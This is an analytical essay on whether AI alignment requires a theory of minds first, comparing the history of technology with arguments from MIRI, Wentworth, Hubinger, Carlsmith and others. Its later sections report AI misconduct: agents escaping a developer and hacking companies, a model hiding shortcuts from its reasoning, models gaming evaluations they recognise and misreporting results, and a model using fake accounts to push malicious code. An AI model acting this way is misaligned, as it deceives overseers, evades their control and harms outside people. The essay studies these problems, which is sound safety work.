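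It can also fail badly. William Cullen, the Scottish chemist whose work on boiling in a vacuum helped Watt, believed that chemical theory would soon improve farming, metalworking and medicines. He and his colleagues worked on purifying salt for preserving fish and on bleaching cloth with lime. Their patrons chose practical problems that nobody understood, as they should have on Mokyr's account, but for decades they got very little for their money. Mokyr argues that the minimum base did not yet exist and that chemistry first had to go through Lavoisier's revolution. The patrons could see that better chemistry would be valuable, but they could not have known that it was still out of reach.

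Mokyr's version gives even less guidance about techniques that don't exist yet. Crawford relies on Nelson's point about X-rays to argue that funders can't rank scientific projects by their immediate usefulness. The argument is strong for inventions like X-rays but less convincing as a general rule, because several of Pasteur's discoveries, which Crawford also describes, came from work on commercial problems. A government that followed Mokyr in 1890 would have paid bacteriologists to study canned food but would have had no particular reason to pay Röntgen to study electrical discharges. It would have needed a separate argument to justify that, such as Arrow's case for trying many different approaches while nobody knows which is best.

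## The case for theory first in AI alignment

Some researchers in AI alignment think that nobody can make a very capable AI safe without first developing a theory of how minds or agents work. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and John Wentworth, an independent researcher. Their case starts with how little design goes into making AI systems.

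### Training without understanding

Unlike a payroll program, which follows rules that a programmer wrote, a large language model runs on billions of numbers that together determine how it turns one piece of text into another. The numbers start out random. During training, the model predicts the next word of some text, and an algorithm adjusts each number slightly to make the right word more likely. This process repeats over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that solve a set task.

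The finished model can write programs and answer questions, but nobody chose its individual numbers, and nobody can say what most of them do. Developers know that rewarding polite answers makes a model more polite. They know much less about why, or about what the model will do in situations unlike its training. In Mokyr's terms, their methods have a narrow epistemic base. MIRI (2025) calls such AI "grown, not crafted". It also quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that an artificial superintelligence would kill everyone if its makers used "anything remotely like current techniques" and had only "the present understanding of AI". The prediction depends partly on what people know, so in principle it could stop applying if they learned more.

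### A science of minds

Soares (2023) writes in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that AI "used to be a science" because early researchers wanted a working theory of cognition. They never found one, and their successors got better results from larger networks and more data. Soares thinks the prospects for aligning AI smarter than people are "quite dim" without a science of artificial minds.

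Soares expects training to produce goals that only resemble what the trainers wanted. He compares it to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but gave them a taste for ice cream, and only when it is frozen. The analogy is loose, since evolution shaped the genes that build a brain, whereas training adjusts the network itself, but his worry doesn't depend on it. A model whose goal is to help people and a model whose goal is to get high ratings may give the same answers throughout training, then act very differently once there is a way to get high ratings without helping. Someone who understood how the model worked could perhaps tell which goal it had. Soares thinks interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, could contribute to a science of how models work.

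This argument resembles the linear model. It applies the dependence claim to one technology and puts understanding before building, the order that the National Science Foundation recommended in 1952.

But Soares doesn't think the linear model holds for technology in general. He says that developers made AI powerful without a theory of minds, and he expects them to learn little about how it works if they take the fastest route to more powerful AI. For him, AI's capabilities are like the steam engine, which worked long before anyone could explain it. He needs a reason why alignment should be different, and the comparison with engineering doesn't provide one, because bicycle makers did well without a theory of balance.

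Soares also thinks the science he wants could be dangerous. If researchers understood the "incredible mess" inside a trained model well enough to aim it, they could also find and fix what made it slow and error-prone. He guesses, without offering evidence, that the gains in capability would come first. Nelson counted unexpected usefulness in favour of basic research, but Soares worries about it, because a discovery about how AI systems think would help everyone trying to make them more powerful. If he is right, a programme of theory without some limit on AI development could make things worse.

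### The first critical try

Alignment researchers can learn from failure, as Smeaton did with his engines, so long as the AI is too weak to do lasting harm. At some point, though, somebody will run an AI that could take control. If its developers have got its goals wrong, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky called this the "first critical try" in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He said that alignment was not impossible in principle, and that people could probably solve it if they had the usual chance to fail and start again.

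Testing the AI beforehand is of limited help. Soares imagines a country considering a man called Bob for dictator. It first makes him mock dictator of his town, and he behaves well. But his neighbours could still beat him up or refuse him the real job, so the trial doesn't show what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI under test lacks the options it would have if it could overpower people. Researchers can try to fool it into believing it has them, but they need a theory of how it thinks to judge whether the imitation is close enough.

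Waiting for a clear warning has a similar problem. A MIRI briefing (2024) argued that a hostile superintelligence would not reveal its full abilities or intentions before it could win. Less capable AI has already given some warnings. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a look back a year after the book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents broke loose within OpenAI in May 2026, soon got onto the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. People survived the incident and could study it, so it was not the critical try. It shows that AI agents can escape their developers' control, but it is much weaker evidence about how an AI would behave if it expected to succeed for good.

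Soares admits that a theory might fail too. His example is Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for two centuries but breaks down near the speed of light. For a satellite in low orbit, Newton's formula for the energy of motion is wrong by less than one part in a billion. At half the speed of light, its result is about a fifth too low. The earlier signs of a problem were tiny, such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. A physicist in 1890 who had one attempt to launch a very fast probe, and no way to test it first, would have relied on Newton's mechanics and missed the target.

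This example is awkward for anyone who wants to rely on theory, because Newton's theory was among the best anyone has had. It supports delay at least as well as it supports research. Soares does draw one practical lesson from it, that people should ask as little as possible of the first powerful AI, since an imperfect theory can be good enough for a modest task, as Newton's laws are for putting a satellite in orbit. Much also depends on how different the critical try would be from the tests before it, and researchers who prefer experiments often expect a smaller difference.

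### Telling real solutions from false ones

If governments stopped AI development and agreed to license only safe projects, officials would have to decide which projects were safe. Soares expects one company to report that its AI rarely says bad words, another that its AI failed a test of whether it could deceive people, and a third that it has set AI systems to watch one another. He doesn't think officials could tell which of these claims, if any, mattered. Companies that want to go ahead also have money and status, and a regulator who can't say what a project is missing will find it hard to keep refusing.

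Soares describes what a mature science would look like from outside. Researchers could write small programs by hand to do things that previously only trained networks could do. They could predict a model's strange failures before anyone observed them. Several teams with these abilities would have competing theories of what happens as AI becomes more capable, and officials could follow the scientists' consensus. Even then, Soares is not enthusiastic about trusting officials, but he thinks a civilisation might survive doing so.

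Mokyr's contrast between Jenner and Semmelweis gives this argument some support. Doctors could test Jenner's vaccine directly, while Semmelweis's results were harder to verify. If alignment is hard to check directly, people will have to judge methods by the theory behind them, and a bad theory may persuade them as easily as a good one.

Wentworth (2024) thinks researchers can't be relied on to pick out the work that matters. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares most of them to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He imagines two newcomers. Alice studies how to get an AI to report what it knows, a problem called "eliciting latent knowledge". After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other. He gets small but visible results, so he keeps going and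 his funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills up with people like Bob, even though nobody can easily measure whether their work makes humanity safer.

Companies may select ideas in a similar way. Wentworth describes a chief executive who consults two experts on AI risk. One says that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing to build powerful AI. The other holds views that could be stretched to justify racing. The company adopts a version of the second expert's views, and the version that spreads through the company supports racing even more.

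The problem Alice couldn't solve shows why feedback can fail when people can't notice the errors. In it, an AI guards a diamond while its owners watch through a camera. If the AI learns to put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the owners will see nothing wrong. They can't reward it for protecting the diamond and punish it for faking the picture, because both look the same. Wentworth thinks many researchers glimpse this difficulty, see no way to start on it, and turn to something easier.

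Wentworth's account of why they do so is mostly a guess about other people's psychology. He says openly that he will not argue for the essay's premise that most of the field works on the wrong problems. One reader replied in a later review, posted under the essay, that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible because researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on. Wentworth accepts that his selection story is compatible with this, since easy problems can also be the right ones.

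His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physicist with a doctorate. He says such people tend to see a way into the hard problems at once. But the difficulty of recognising real solutions applies to theorists too. A physicist who feels he is making progress could be wrong, just as Bob could, and a theory of agents may be even harder to test than a debate between two AI systems.

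### What the linear model has to do with it

One way to separate these arguments is to imagine that a failed attempt to align a superintelligence did no lasting harm, and that everyone could see it had failed. Developers could try again, so there would be no critical try. Officials could judge methods by their results, as doctors judged Jenner's. The only argument left would be that engineering needs science, and the steam engine, the bicycle and vaccination all count against a strong version of it.

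Suppose instead that historians proved that no technology had ever needed earlier science. That would seriously weaken the argument that alignment needs a science of minds. The other two arguments would barely change, because they rest on the claim that two things inventors normally rely on, the chance to correct a mistake and a way to recognise one, may be missing when the AI is powerful enough. Kline and Rosenberg complained that the linear model leaves out feedback. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that engineers normally need feedback, which is why they fear a case where it might not be available.

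### Natural latents

MIRI spent 2013 to 2018 mainly on mathematical problems about agents, which it called "agent foundations". Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician, is developing a theory of agents that learn and hopes to use it to prove guarantees about how an AI will behave. Wentworth studies what he calls natural abstractions, concepts that very different minds would arrive at because of how the world is organised. If "diamond" or "person" is such a concept, an AI probably has a version of it, and people could refer to it. If the AI's concepts match none of ours, it isn't clear how anyone could tell it what to protect.

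The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that two models can make the same predictions and have completely different internal structures. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one model's concepts must still translate into another's. In their set-up, two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same data in two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. They agree on how likely every observation is, but each explains the observations with their own hidden variables, called latents.

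Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two photographs of the same bicycle, which is either red or blue and may have a basket. Each photograph was taken in sun or shade, independently of the other. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions.

*Mediation* means that the latent accounts for everything the photographs have in common. Once someone knows its value, seeing one photograph tells them nothing more about the other. For a latent Λ, this is

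P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).

*Redundancy* means that anyone could work out the latent from either photograph alone. If H(Λ | *X*) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing *X*, this is

H(Λ | *X*₁) = H(Λ | *X*₂) = 0.

| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | No, since both photographs also show whether there is a basket | Yes |
| Colour and basket | Yes | Yes |
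| Colour, basket and the light in the first photograph | Yes | No, since the second photograph doesn't show it |

Only "colour and basket" is natural. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation must contain enough information to work out Alice's. In Bob's model, only his latent connects the two photographs. Each photograph shows the colour and the basket, so his latent must contain that information.

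They also prove the converse. Bob could use either photograph as his latent, since each accounts for everything the two have in common. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers both choices, her latent has to be recoverable from each photograph alone, which is the redundancy condition. If she had included the light in the first photograph, Bob could not have worked it out from the second.

Exact natural latents are rare, so the theorems also allow small errors. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The exact bias satisfies mediation, but nobody could recover it perfectly from one batch. Whether most of the flips came up heads is nearly redundant. If every bias is equally likely before any flips, the two batches disagree on this only about one time in fifty. The theorem then implies that the bias nearly determines which side came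 up more often. A more physical example is a gas at a steady temperature. Distant parts of the gas share the temperature, and once it is known, the motion of the molecules in one part reveals nothing about those in another.

Wentworth and Lorell chose the problem because they want people and AI to be able to share concepts, so Stokes would probably have called their research use-inspired rather than purely curiosity-driven. They also rely on other people's experiments as evidence that shared concepts are common. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and researchers can sometimes combine parts of separately trained networks into one that works.

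Wentworth suggested in 2022 that researchers might one day find, inside a trained AI, both its concept of what people want and the machinery it uses to search for plans, and then point the machinery at the concept. The 2025 theorem would help only with finding the concept, by giving a condition under which a concept inside the AI is sure to correspond to a human one.

By late 2025 the programme had a definition and a solid theorem about when translation must be possible, but it was still a long way from a method for aligning a trained AI. The theorem proves that a translation exists, but it gives no way to find the right variable among billions of numbers. It applies only when the two agents make the same predictions about the observations in question, and a superintelligence would presumably predict many things better than people do. Natural latents don't always exist, and it isn't obvious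 that human values are one. Even a perfect translation would show only that the AI has the concept, not that the AI cares about it. Soares makes the same point about language models that answer moral questions well.

Far more people work on experiments than on theory. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts the number working on "iterative alignment", adjusting models by training on their output, at over 500 full-time equivalents, which it calls an estimate "in some sense". One commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to the core problem.

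### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI has changed its strategy several times. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He soon decided that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment. In 2017 it added a set of engineering-heavy projects to its mathematical work. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

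Soares was describing the engineering-heavy push, though people sometimes treat this as theorists admitting that theory had failed. Still, MIRI says in its own history that by 2020 its leaders doubted that any of its existing research directions, including the mathematical work, would succeed in time.

MIRI announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time and because the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. In a late 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. That is very little time to develop a new science, since thermodynamics took longer just to get from Carnot's book to Clausius's correction.

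Soares and Yudkowsky went further than the organisation. They thought people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, for instance by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment entirely to the smarter people who result. This is an unusual version of theory first, because it puts another very difficult technology ahead of the theory.

Lisa, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed with the change in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. Lisa wanted more empirical work aimed at government advisers and AI companies, and thought MIRI's experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

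By December 2025, MIRI had a communications team and a governance team and supported only "a small amount" of alignment research of its own. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, a category that also covers most of its governance work. Donors supported the new direction. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which helped roughly triple its reserves.

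MIRI's governance researchers now work on how to stop AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while people keep using today's safe applications. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier paper, the team considered four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and found that all but one carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In the remaining one, countries build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it.

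MIRI still holds the view behind theory-first alignment, that the alignment problem should be solved before anyone builds superintelligence. It wants AI development to stop until somebody has solved it. MIRI has mostly stopped looking for the solution itself and is trying to give others more time to look. A halt would not produce a theory, however. One reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would not also sponsor the research that the pause was for, and another replied that MIRI still sponsored some.

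Some people who favour theory think MIRI gave up too soon. The commenter who counted ten to twenty original attempts thought this was far too few to show that the problem was hopeless, and pointed to the physicists of the late nineteenth century, who spent decades looking for the ether until Einstein did without it. In a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, another reader, who considers the broad goals of agent foundations essential, wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that all such approaches were doomed. That conclusion goes too far, because MIRI's leaders had mainly judged that time was short. Their judgment is little evidence about whether a larger group with different ideas, or with several more decades, could find a theory.

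## Whether the critique counts against theory-first alignment

Few AI alignment researchers cite the historians of the linear model, but many argue from the same history. They point out that engineers built steam engines and aircraft before anyone had a good theory of them, and suggest that developers might also be able to align AI before anyone has a good theory of minds.

The historians' evidence supports only part of that inference. It refutes the sequence claim, so nobody can argue that alignment needs a theory first simply because every technology does. But Soares and Yudkowsky don't rely on that argument, because they think the first critical try makes alignment an exception. Kline and Rosenberg took their examples from industries where a firm could redesign a product that failed. Those examples apply to alignment only if people can learn enough from the failures they survive, a premise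 that comes from alignment researchers, not from the historians.

### The argument from the history of ideas

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes a simple version of this inference from the history of AI. It argues that nearly all progress in deep learning, the method behind today's AI, came from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and predicts that alignment will come the same way.

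Research on making AI more capable is a closer comparison to alignment than steam engines are, since alignment researchers work on the same networks with many of the same tools. But capabilities researchers can measure whether a change to a network makes it predict text better. It is much less clear that alignment has an equally reliable measure.

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, argues more broadly that most subjects made little progress until somebody found a dependable way to gather evidence. In this account, a subject without new evidence splits into schools, each with a charismatic founder, and the followers refine their arguments against one another for generations. Chemistry was like this before the seventeenth century, as was much of medicine before the twentieth. Millidge fears that alignment could follow the same pattern.

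Millidge gives evolution as one example of how bad people are at reasoning their way to new conclusions. The theory follows from a few facts that any farmer could have noticed: offspring resemble their parents, some animals leave more offspring than others, and the difference depends partly on inherited traits. Yet nobody put these facts together convincingly until Darwin and Wallace in the nineteenth century.

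Errors also build up in a long argument. Suppose that a theory takes 20 steps, that each has a 95 percent chance of being right, and that one mistake ruins the conclusion. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of reaching the right answer is

0.95²⁰ = 36 percent.

Now suppose that researchers can run an experiment after every fifth step, and that it always reveals any mistake in those five. Each group of five has a 77 percent chance of being right, so the researchers will sometimes have to redo a group. On average they will take about 26 steps instead of 20, but they will end up with the right answer. Mathematicians can catch errors without experiments by checking proofs, but checking a proof doesn't show whether its assumptions describe a real AI.

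Millidge's own cases are mixed. Steelmakers used the Bessemer process for decades before scientists could explain it well. But James Clerk Maxwell worked out the theory behind radio before anyone built a radio, and physicists knew most of the theory of nuclear weapons in advance. Even these theories rested on earlier experiments. Millidge thinks Einstein's relativity is almost the only major advance that came from reasoning alone.

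This is an argument against theory without evidence. Millidge still wants a theory, because only a general one could cover AI that doesn't exist yet. Millidge proposes building it from experiments, such as deliberately training small models to deceive people and studying them while they are harmless. Millidge also accepts that a fifty-year gap between the first superintelligence and a theory of it, like the gap between Watt and Carnot, would probably be fatal. If lessons from weak AI didn't carry over to stronger AI, and nobody could safely confine a stronger AI for study, Millidge would share Yudkowsky's pessimism.

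### Histories of things that worked

A history of successful technologies is a biased sample. Historians write about steam engines partly because steam engines became reliable, and they write less about devices that people tinkered with for years and then abandoned. Suppose, for illustration, that inventors had tried to develop 110 technologies:

| | Tried | Became reliable | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
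| Without a theory | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| With a theory first | 10 | 8 | 80% |

Theory made success four times as likely in this example. But a historian who studied only the 28 reliable technologies would find that 20 of them, or 71 percent, had come before their theory, and could easily conclude that theory hardly matters. An AI developer needs to know how often technologies without a theory succeed, and the historian's figure doesn't measure that because it covers only successes.

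A full count of successes and failures could still favor working without theory. People have also forgotten many theories that led to nothing useful, and William Cullen's patrons waited decades for chemical theory to help industry. Nobody seems to have made that count, so the steam engine shows that success without theory is possible, but not that it is likely.

The historical record is even more biased about extinction, the risk that alignment researchers worry about most. No historian would be alive to describe a technology that had killed everybody, so the record would contain no such case whether past technologies had carried a tiny risk of extinction or a large one. Smaller disasters do leave records, and people can put up with an unreliable machine for a long time. Steam boilers kept exploding throughout the nineteenth century and killed thousands of people, yet the steam engine still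 counts as a success.

### The steam engine on Olah's scale

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) describes a scale that Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew to show how hard alignment might be, from very easy to impossible. Between these extremes, Olah marked the steam engine, the Apollo programme, and P versus NP, a question in theoretical computer science that mathematicians had failed to answer for half a century.

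Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses the scale in his late 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks alignment is no harder than the steam engine if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, and he expects them to manage that. But he thinks it could easily be as hard as Apollo, and that experience so far has done little to rule this out.

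His reason is that developers have so far had an easy version of the problem. People could read what a model had done and judge whether it was bad, and models that misbehaved in tests often wrote down their bad reasons in plain view. Hubinger expects this to change as AI does work too complicated for people to follow and gets better at hiding its aims. He worries most about training AI for long projects in the real world, such as running a company, because gaining money and influence helps with almost any such project. Early in 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from this at 20 to 25 percent, and nearly two years later he thought developers had barely begun such training.

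Olah's scale measures how hard the problem is, not how much harm a failure would do. Even a fairly easy problem could be fatal to people who had only one attempt at it. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* makes this objection to Hubinger. Its example is Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes in 1769 and reportedly crashed it into a wall. Earlier steam engines were stationary water pumps, so nobody working on them had needed brakes. An engineer in 1765 who would die if the first vehicle failed could have known everything about pumps and still had a poor chance of surviving.

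One reply is that weaker AI systems provide many trials before the one that matters. A reader commenting on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that AI has improved very smoothly, and that today's models are already quite capable and well aligned. Developers could use them to monitor the next generation.

Cugnot's crash suggests that this reply works only if weaker systems already have the dangerous system's problems in a milder form. Engineers could have learned about brakes from a small, slow carriage at little risk, but not from a thousand more pumps. If AI gradually becomes better at deceiving people, researchers can learn from early models that deceive clumsily. But if an AI begins to deceive people only when it is good enough to succeed, researchers will learn little about deception from earlier models.

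Yudkowsky also draws on the history of trial and error in *AGI Ruin*. His example is the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, before finding that a much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, worked better.

Training sends a correction backwards through the network's layers, and each layer multiplies the correction by the function's slope. A sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter, so after ten layers the sigmoids alone have shrunk the correction to less than a millionth of its size (0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095). The simpler function has a slope of 1 for positive inputs, so it doesn't shrink the correction for those inputs.

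Yudkowsky expects the first critical try to rely on alignment's equivalent of sigmoids, because there won't have been time to find anything better. The example supports his point that trial and error can take a long time. It also shows the value of fairly modest theory, since anyone who knows calculus can work out why the sigmoid works badly in a deep network.

### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

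Wilbur and Orville Wright also had to limit their failures, because a pilot who lost control of an aeroplane could die. Jason Crawford, whose "gap" model treats science as the foundation of invention, used the Wrights as an example of trial and error. They had no adequate theory of flight, and they replaced the published aerodynamic tables with their own measurements. In Crawford's view, they could not have solved the problem of control without building and testing an aeroplane.

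Wentworth replied that this was technically true but misleading. Testing an aeroplane that nobody could control was very dangerous, so the Wrights had to solve most of the problem before they built one. They studied birds, flew kites, tested parts separately and measured the forces on small wings in a homemade wind tunnel. In his view they relied very little on a robust theory or on trial and error with the aeroplane itself. He asked what the equivalent of a kite or a wind tunnel would be for AI.

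A wind tunnel is useful only if air flows around a small wing in much the same way as around a large one. The Wrights could check this against their gliders. Later engineers had a theory of when the comparison holds. They compared the *Reynolds number* of the model with that of the aircraft:

speed × length × density of the air / viscosity of the air.

At the same speed, a one-tenth-scale model needs air ten times as dense to match the airflow around the full-size aircraft, so engineers built wind tunnels filled with compressed air. They did not need this theory before the first aeroplane flew, but it helped them judge when a safe test could replace a dangerous one. Alignment researchers have no established equivalent for judging when results from a weak AI would hold for a superintelligence.

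Alignment researchers' closest equivalent to a wind tunnel may be what Hubinger and others call a *model organism*, an AI that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw. Because they know the flaw is there, they can check whether a method detects or removes it. Hubinger thinks the best evidence that a training method is safe may eventually have to come from trying it on model organisms first. But a flaw that people know how to create may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, so success with model organisms is weaker evidence about real models.

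### Whether tests of current AI can be trusted

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, answers arguments like Soares's story about Bob, the mock dictator. He points out that people often make good predictions about situations they have never tested. He can be confident that a man he knows, also called Bob, won't stab him with a butcher's knife, without testing this by handing him one. So a critic has to explain why the chance to take over would change what an AI does. One explanation Carlsmith takes seriously is that the AI may have been misleading its testers all along.

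Experience in 2026 gives some reason to doubt the tests. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have missed these.

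Google could find this out because it had another way to tell when the model had taken a shortcut, and in that sense its feedback worked. If the task had been too complex for anyone to check independently, Google would have seen only the 61 percent fall. Carlsmith distinguishes training a model against a detection method from using that method only to check the model afterwards, which is less likely to teach the model to hide anything. But developers who keep changing a model until the check finds nothing may also end up with one that passes the check and still has the problem.

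AI models have also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic looked for this inside Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36, 35 and 32 percent. cheema complains that Anthropic said little about how the choices had changed, so outsiders can't tell how far to adjust the audit's other results.

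A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports how often Claude Fable 5.2 and its predecessor cheated on a task designed to tempt them. Some of the prompts began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
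| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A developer who tested both models with the line would think the new one cheated 87 percent less. Without the line, the improvement was only about 40 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task. peralice also warns against judging results by eye, because Fable 5.2's solutions at first looked so honest that peralice suspected the grading software was flagging them wrongly, but the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

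Treating a situation as a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may do things it would otherwise avoid if nothing around it seems real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had put them online.

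The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models recognise the test.

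More runs could not easily settle that disagreement. A model that did nothing wrong in 43 runs could still have a true rate of wrong actions of almost 7 percent, since at that rate the chance of 43 clean runs is 0.933⁴³, or about 5 percent, the usual threshold for ruling something out. Several thousand clean runs would bring the limit below a tenth of a percent. But they would all still be tests, so the result would apply to other situations only if the model behaved the same way in them.

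These incidents also show empirical alignment working much as its supporters say it should. People survived them, investigated them and changed their practices. The institute no longer leaves the internet connected by default. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the first four. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". None of this required a theory of minds. However, one of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. A seven-month delay would matter much more with an AI that could exploit it.

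So the evidence supports the theorists' worry that tests are becoming less trustworthy, but it gives weaker support to their remedy, because better instruments might help as much as a theory. Hubinger argues that a more capable model may get better at acting well in tests, but won't necessarily get better at not thinking about the fact that it is acting. Researchers who can look inside the model might then still catch it. Anthropic's 43 percent figure came from this type of inspection.

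### Theory that aims at a safety case

Nuclear regulators also have to judge a danger that they can't test freely. They ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. American regulators expect a new reactor design to have a theoretical risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. To demonstrate that from experience alone, at the usual 95 percent confidence, an operator would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, because

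(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 5 percent.

Engineers instead estimate how often each part fails and use physics to work out which combinations of failures would damage the core. If a pump fails once in 100 times when needed, and so does its backup, they will both fail at once one time in 10,000, provided nothing tends to break them together. The engineers need to understand the plant to know whether that condition holds.

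Some AI safety researchers want basic research aimed at making such arguments possible for AI. They take the phrase "use-inspired basic research" from Stokes, so this is one place where alignment researchers use the literature on the linear model. They compare judging a powerful AI today to estimating the risk of a reactor without nuclear physics. In their proposal, people who test AI systems would tell theorists what they can't yet justify, and theorists would choose problems accordingly. This would probably suit interpretability better than the more abstract work on agents, which is harder to connect to any current test.

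Companies already write arguments that resemble safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in newer ones. A steam engineer might have vouched for a boiler in the same way. This argument from experience would be weaker if relevant abilities changed suddenly as models grew, or if models recognised tests more often than Anthropic believes, and the report lists both possibilities among its limitations.

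In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence" problem, because researchers must show that an AI will not do certain things, even under pressure, and can't ethically test it until it fails. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim. The sample is small, but the result implies that fewer than 28 percent of papers probably cite such checks. Theorists and experimenters could both seek more of them without settling whether theory or experiment should come first.

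Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a theory to grow out of working systems, and cite steam engines and aeroplanes as precedents. They have an advantage over Carnot, because a researcher can record every number in a network while it trains. The rule for changing those numbers is also known exactly:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error.

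Anyone can predict how the step size will affect training in a toy network with one weight *w* and an error of (*w* − 3)²/2 before running it. The slope is *w* − 3, so each step multiplies the distance from the best value, 3, by (1 − step size). A step size of 0.1 shrinks the distance by a tenth each time, while a step size above 2 makes it grow, so training fails.

Nobody can solve a large language model in this way, but Simon and colleagues point to simple laws that hold approximately for large networks. Some predict how performance improves with more data and computing power. Other results let developers choose settings on a small network and reuse them on a large one, much as engineers do with a wind tunnel.

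These successes mostly concern how well a network learns. Simon and colleagues hope that their theory will give AI safety a rigorous foundation, but they say the field prefers accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case. A law could predict a model's average error precisely and still miss the one situation in which the model deceives its developers. Their precedents are also a reason not to rely on such a theory arriving in time. If deep learning develops as the steam engine did, the theory will come after the networks are powerful, which is the order that Soares fears.

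### Whether AI makes theory cheaper

One objection to theory-first alignment is that people would need decades to develop the theory. This objection may be getting weaker because AI systems now prove major theorems in mathematics. How much weaker depends on which parts of the work still require people.

Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. *Empirical alignment research* makes predictions that experiments can test. He groups it with ordinary science, in which he includes mathematics because people can reliably check proofs. *Conceptual alignment research* can't be checked in either way, so people can judge it only by thinking and arguing, as they do in philosophy. The division doesn't depend on how original the ideas are. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in his sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

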